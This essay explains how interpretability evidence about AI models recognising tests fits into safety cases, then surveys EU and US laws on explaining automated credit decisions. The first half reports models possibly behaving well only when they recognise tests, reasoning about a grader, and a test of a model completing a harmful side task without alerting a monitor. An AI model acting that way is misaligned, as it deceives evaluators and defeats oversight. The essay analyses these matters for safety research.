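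Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the findings about recognition. It limited Mythos Preview to a small number of partners because ordinary tests had shown that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Internal analysis had more influence on training than on these release decisions. Anthropic sampled transcripts from training, used features to flag suspicious ones and sometimes fixed the problems this revealed. It never trained the model directly on the features, presumably because a model might learn to avoid activating them without behaving better.

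The analysis may still have been useful for release decisions, since a company has no reason to hold back a model when it finds nothing alarming. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. But a check is more reassuring if we know what result would have stopped the release. Companies could state this in advance, for instance by saying how large an increase in misbehaviour under steering would make them delay a model.

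OpenAI's most comparable decision also came after monitored use revealed problems that earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model had behaved badly. OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and improve monitoring, then restored limited access.

In August, OpenAI said it was expanding its monitoring of written reasoning. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company's monitoring also includes classifiers that read activations. These classifiers resemble the linear probes that Google DeepMind researchers tested on harmful requests.

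### Internal evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss how to apply it to advanced AI. A simple safety case for a language model might have three steps:

1. The model rarely misbehaves in tests.
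2. It will behave in use much as it did in the tests.
3. Safeguards will catch most of the remaining misbehaviour.

Internal evidence about recognition is mainly relevant to step 2. Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview follows these three steps, although the company didn't present it that way. Anthropic considered 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

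If the model recognises 29% of tests and never misbehaves in those, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 71%. Its misbehaviour rate in the tests it doesn't recognise is then about 1.4 times the measured rate (1/0.71). Tests that understate a small risk by that much may still be useful.

However, the average could hide a larger error in some scenarios. The model was especially likely to recognise tests about shutting it down or giving it a lot of freedom when the stakes were high, which are the tests people most want to trust. If it recognised 90% of them, the true rate could be ten times the measured one. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could also score well on them.

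For step 3, Anthropic relied mostly on behavioural tests and little on knowledge of the mechanism. It told the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When the model could reason at length and the monitor could read that reasoning, the model succeeded in only about 4–5% of attempts. The company took this and similar tests as moderately strong evidence that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex tasks in secret.

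An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates recognition in that later model. It also objects that many of the evaluators are models from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The same worry applies to the tool that measured recognition in Mythos Preview, because Anthropic built the tool from an earlier version of that model. The review concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

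### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that interpretability could become something like a brain scan for AI, which companies would use to look for deception and other problems before releasing a model. He wanted it to detect most problems reliably by 2027. The following month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deception. He thought behavioural testing wouldn't either, and recommended combining several imperfect methods.

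Amodei was right that companies could use these methods on their most advanced models, and Anthropic did so five months later. The experiments on recognition showed something testers could not have learned from the models' remarks. Amodei's deadline has not passed. But a scan is reliable only if it rarely misses a problem, and nobody knows how often these scans miss deception, except in audits where the flaws were planted.

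The evidence so far fits Nanda's position better. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, but Anthropic describes these experiments as "far from airtight". In one episode with Mythos Preview, the tool that describes activations found reasoning about a grader in roughly 10% of the text, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for this. Anthropic trusts the first tool in this case and suspects that the autoencoder was too small. If so, an auditor who had used only the autoencoder would have missed the reasoning about a grader.

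Barez and colleagues similarly treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, and they include false confidence from partial understanding among its risks. An internal test that misses half of all problems is still worth running if it finds some that behavioural tests miss, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that there are no problems.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic may understand why its model behaves better in tests, but that does not make the model transparent to anyone else. The public sees charts, selected features and short excerpts from transcripts. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, discusses the signs of concealment but draws on Anthropic's own card. It therefore offers an independent interpretation of the findings but no independent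 evidence that they are correct.

Anthropic limits what it reveals about its test scenarios because the details might end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise the tests. More disclosure would help people check current results but could make future tests less trustworthy. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested Mythos Preview before its release, but testing a model's behaviour is not enough to check claims about its activations.

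In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. How much this adds to justified trust depends on what the evaluators can see and do. With transcripts alone, they could look for misconduct and infer motives, much as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. To check a claim about silent recognition, they would also need to read and change the activations of the version the company plans to release, choose their own control patterns and run unpublished tests. They could do this without publishing the scenarios, so later models would be less likely to learn them.

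## What laws on transparency and explanation require

Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators voluntarily, so they can also decide how much to show them. The law can force companies to reveal more, but a borrower who was refused a loan, a bank that buys a lending model and a regulator have quite different rights to information. Lawmakers describe almost all of these rights as transparency.

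In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties. In the United States, a federal law on credit and a new Illinois law on large AI developers are the most relevant here. In early October 2026, the main duties stood as follows:

| Law | Who receives information | What they receive | In effect? |
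|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to an automated decision | An account of how the system reached it | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system | Instructions, including evidence of how the system behaves | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People who deal with an AI system or see its output | Disclosure that AI is involved | Mostly |
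| AI Act, Article 53 | Regulators, companies that build on a general-purpose model, and the public | Disclosure, including test results for regulators | For models released since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk system | A partial account of the decision | In practice, from December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refused applicant | The main reasons | Yes |
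| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The public and independent auditors | Disclosure of safety plans, and evidence of compliance | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the leading judgment on what people in her position may learn about such an assessment.

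The GDPR entitles CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna refused because it thought the firm had complied, although the firm had told her nothing new since.

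CK went to court again, and an expert worked out what she would need:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to see scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the explanation matched the firm's actual results, which is a kind of behavioural testing.

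The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which data the firm used and how, since she can't effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The firm can't avoid this duty by saying its calculations are too complex to explain.

It also cannot just hand over a complex formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court therefore required something other than full disclosure of the mechanism. It objected to complexity, so a bank with a one-line income rule could presumably meet the duty by stating the rule.

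For a more complicated model, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The firm could find this out by running its model again with a different income, without analysing how the model works. (The result would assume that none of her other data changed.)

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If equal weighting gave CK a very good score, something else must have led to the refusal. The Court held that the firm would have to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the profile behind the refusal. An explanation that also lists conditions that made no difference should fail too, because it would mislead her about which data mattered.

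### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

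This is a reasonable compromise, since someone independent can see the formula without the firm's competitors seeing it. But CK may still be unable to check the explanation herself, and the Vienna court had worried that companies could then give false explanations without being caught. An authority could check the explanation against the formula, but only if it has the time and expertise, and CK would have to trust it to do so.

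### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions that a computer makes alone. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court read this broadly. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The rule may not cover a loan decision if the loan officer gives the score only some weight.

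The AI Act covers more of these cases. The current text of *Article 86*, published by the European Commission, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, which the organisation that used the system must provide. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the National Law Review notes that credit assessment is on that list. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An AlgoSoc article argues that the right's practical effect may therefore be limited. That is probably true for fully automated refusals, but less so for refusals by a loan officer.

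Nobody can use the right in Article 86 yet, because no AI system in the EU is legally high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the draft amendments, explained that Article 86 could formally apply before the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but would have no practical effect until those rules applied. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays those rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

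The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that keeps using a model from 2027 without significantly changing its design may therefore never have to give its applicants an explanation under Article 86, although they would still have their rights under the GDPR.

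### Information for users, regulators and the public

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a bank that buys a high-risk lending model will have rights against the seller. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*), where deployers are the organisations that use a system. The seller must also provide complete and correct instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

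Most of this is evidence of how a system behaves. If the instructions list which applicants a model assesses badly, a loan officer can decide how far to trust it without knowing how it works. The Act requires only an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency, and information about tools for explaining outputs only "where applicable", though one could read "interpret a system's output" as requiring more, such as the reasons for each recommendation. Technical standards could settle what the Act requires, but they were late, which was one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the duty.

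Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires much less. According to the European Commission, companies must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Organisations must also disclose deepfakes and tell people about systems that try to recognise their emotions. Companies whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Someone who is told that she is talking to a chatbot knows that its sympathy isn't a person's, but she can't tell from the notice whether its advice is good.

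Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and what the tests found, and give this to regulators on request. They must also inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from all of these duties except the summary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2027 as the deadline for models released before August 2025 to comply.

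Regulators can therefore learn facts that many companies keep from the public, including a model's size. The documents describe how the developer built the network, but not what the network learned to do. A developer can fully document its design choices without knowing, for example, how the model adds two numbers.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which spells out the Act's details, require American lenders to tell refused applicants either the specific reasons for the refusal or that they have a right to ask for them. A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

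The reasons don't have to be very informative, though. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at her address too long or not long enough. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But it doesn't have to show that the factor affects repayment, so the applicant may receive a faithful explanation of a bad rule.

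The commentary also accepts more than one way to pick the main reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed, or with all applicants. The lender in the earlier example adds income to twice savings (both in thousands) and requires a score of 80. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 12 scores 64. Suppose people who narrowly pass average 50 in income and 15 in savings, while all applicants average 52 in income and 30 in savings.

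| Compared with | Points she loses on income | Points she loses on savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who narrowly passed | 10 | 6 | Income |
| All applicants | 12 | 36 | Savings |

Both answers are correct about the model. A real notice would list both factors, but a lender whose model uses dozens has to leave most out, and the choice of comparison affects which ones the applicant sees.

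The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, once applied these rules firmly to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. According to Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, lenders were responsible even when another company supplied the model. The CFPB (2023) later said that lenders could not tick a reason on its sample form that did not accurately describe the real one.

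The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). This did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders with opaque models still have to give specific reasons. But the Bureau's official statement that complexity is no excuse is no longer in effect, and lenders may reasonably expect the Bureau to enforce the requirement less strictly.

### Audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers must hire an outside auditor every year. They must also publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, much as California and New York require. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audits don't start until 2028.

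According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditors will assess whether developers comply with the law. This could help people decide whether to trust a developer, because they would no longer have to take its word that it follows the rules. The audits would be weaker evidence about the model, because a developer could comply fully and still have a model with a flaw that nobody has found. Auditors checking compliance may also not get the access to activations they would need to check a claim such as Anthropic's about silent recognition of tests.

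### Which explanations would be enough

A post-hoc explanation could satisfy the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act or the American credit rules if it is faithful. A lender that uses an explanation tool should therefore test its explanations by intervening on the model's inputs. If the tool gives late payments as the reason for a decision, the lender can remove them from the application and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

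If the model still refuses the applicant, the explanation isn't necessarily wrong, because another fact might also be enough for a refusal. Tests on the inputs suit these duties well because the duties concern individual decisions and the lender can always run its own model. The lender doesn't need a causal model of why people default to satisfy the law.

None of these duties requires a mechanistic explanation of a large network. An account of thousands of neurons would not help CK and would fail the CJEU's intelligibility test. Mechanistic work could be more useful to sellers of high-risk systems, who must warn buyers about the systems' limits, or to auditors looking for flaws that ordinary tests miss. Article 50 requires no explanation, and providing one would not replace the required notice.

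### Duties that companies can meet on paper

A common objection is that companies can comply with such laws while the people affected learn nothing useful. CK's case supports this objection. A public authority accepted "equal weighting" as an adequate explanation, even though it didn't explain why she was refused. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after she had won in Austria, and it did not settle her dispute. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a CJEU press release, notes that this remains the national court's job.

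The objection is strongest against notices and general documentation, which a company can produce without anyone reading them. Reasons for a decision can be useful even when they are brief. A loan applicant who is refused for "late payments" but has never paid late knows that the lender has made a mistake, and she can ask it to correct her records without understanding the model. But if her records are right, she learns very little from that reason about how many late payments are too many, or whether the lender will refuse her again next year.

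*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU used a similar standard for the GDPR. Regulators could test whether companies meet this standard by giving ordinary people a lender's explanations, including some that contain errors, and seeing whether they notice the errors. They could also ask these readers what the lender would decide if one fact were different, and compare their answers with the model's output.
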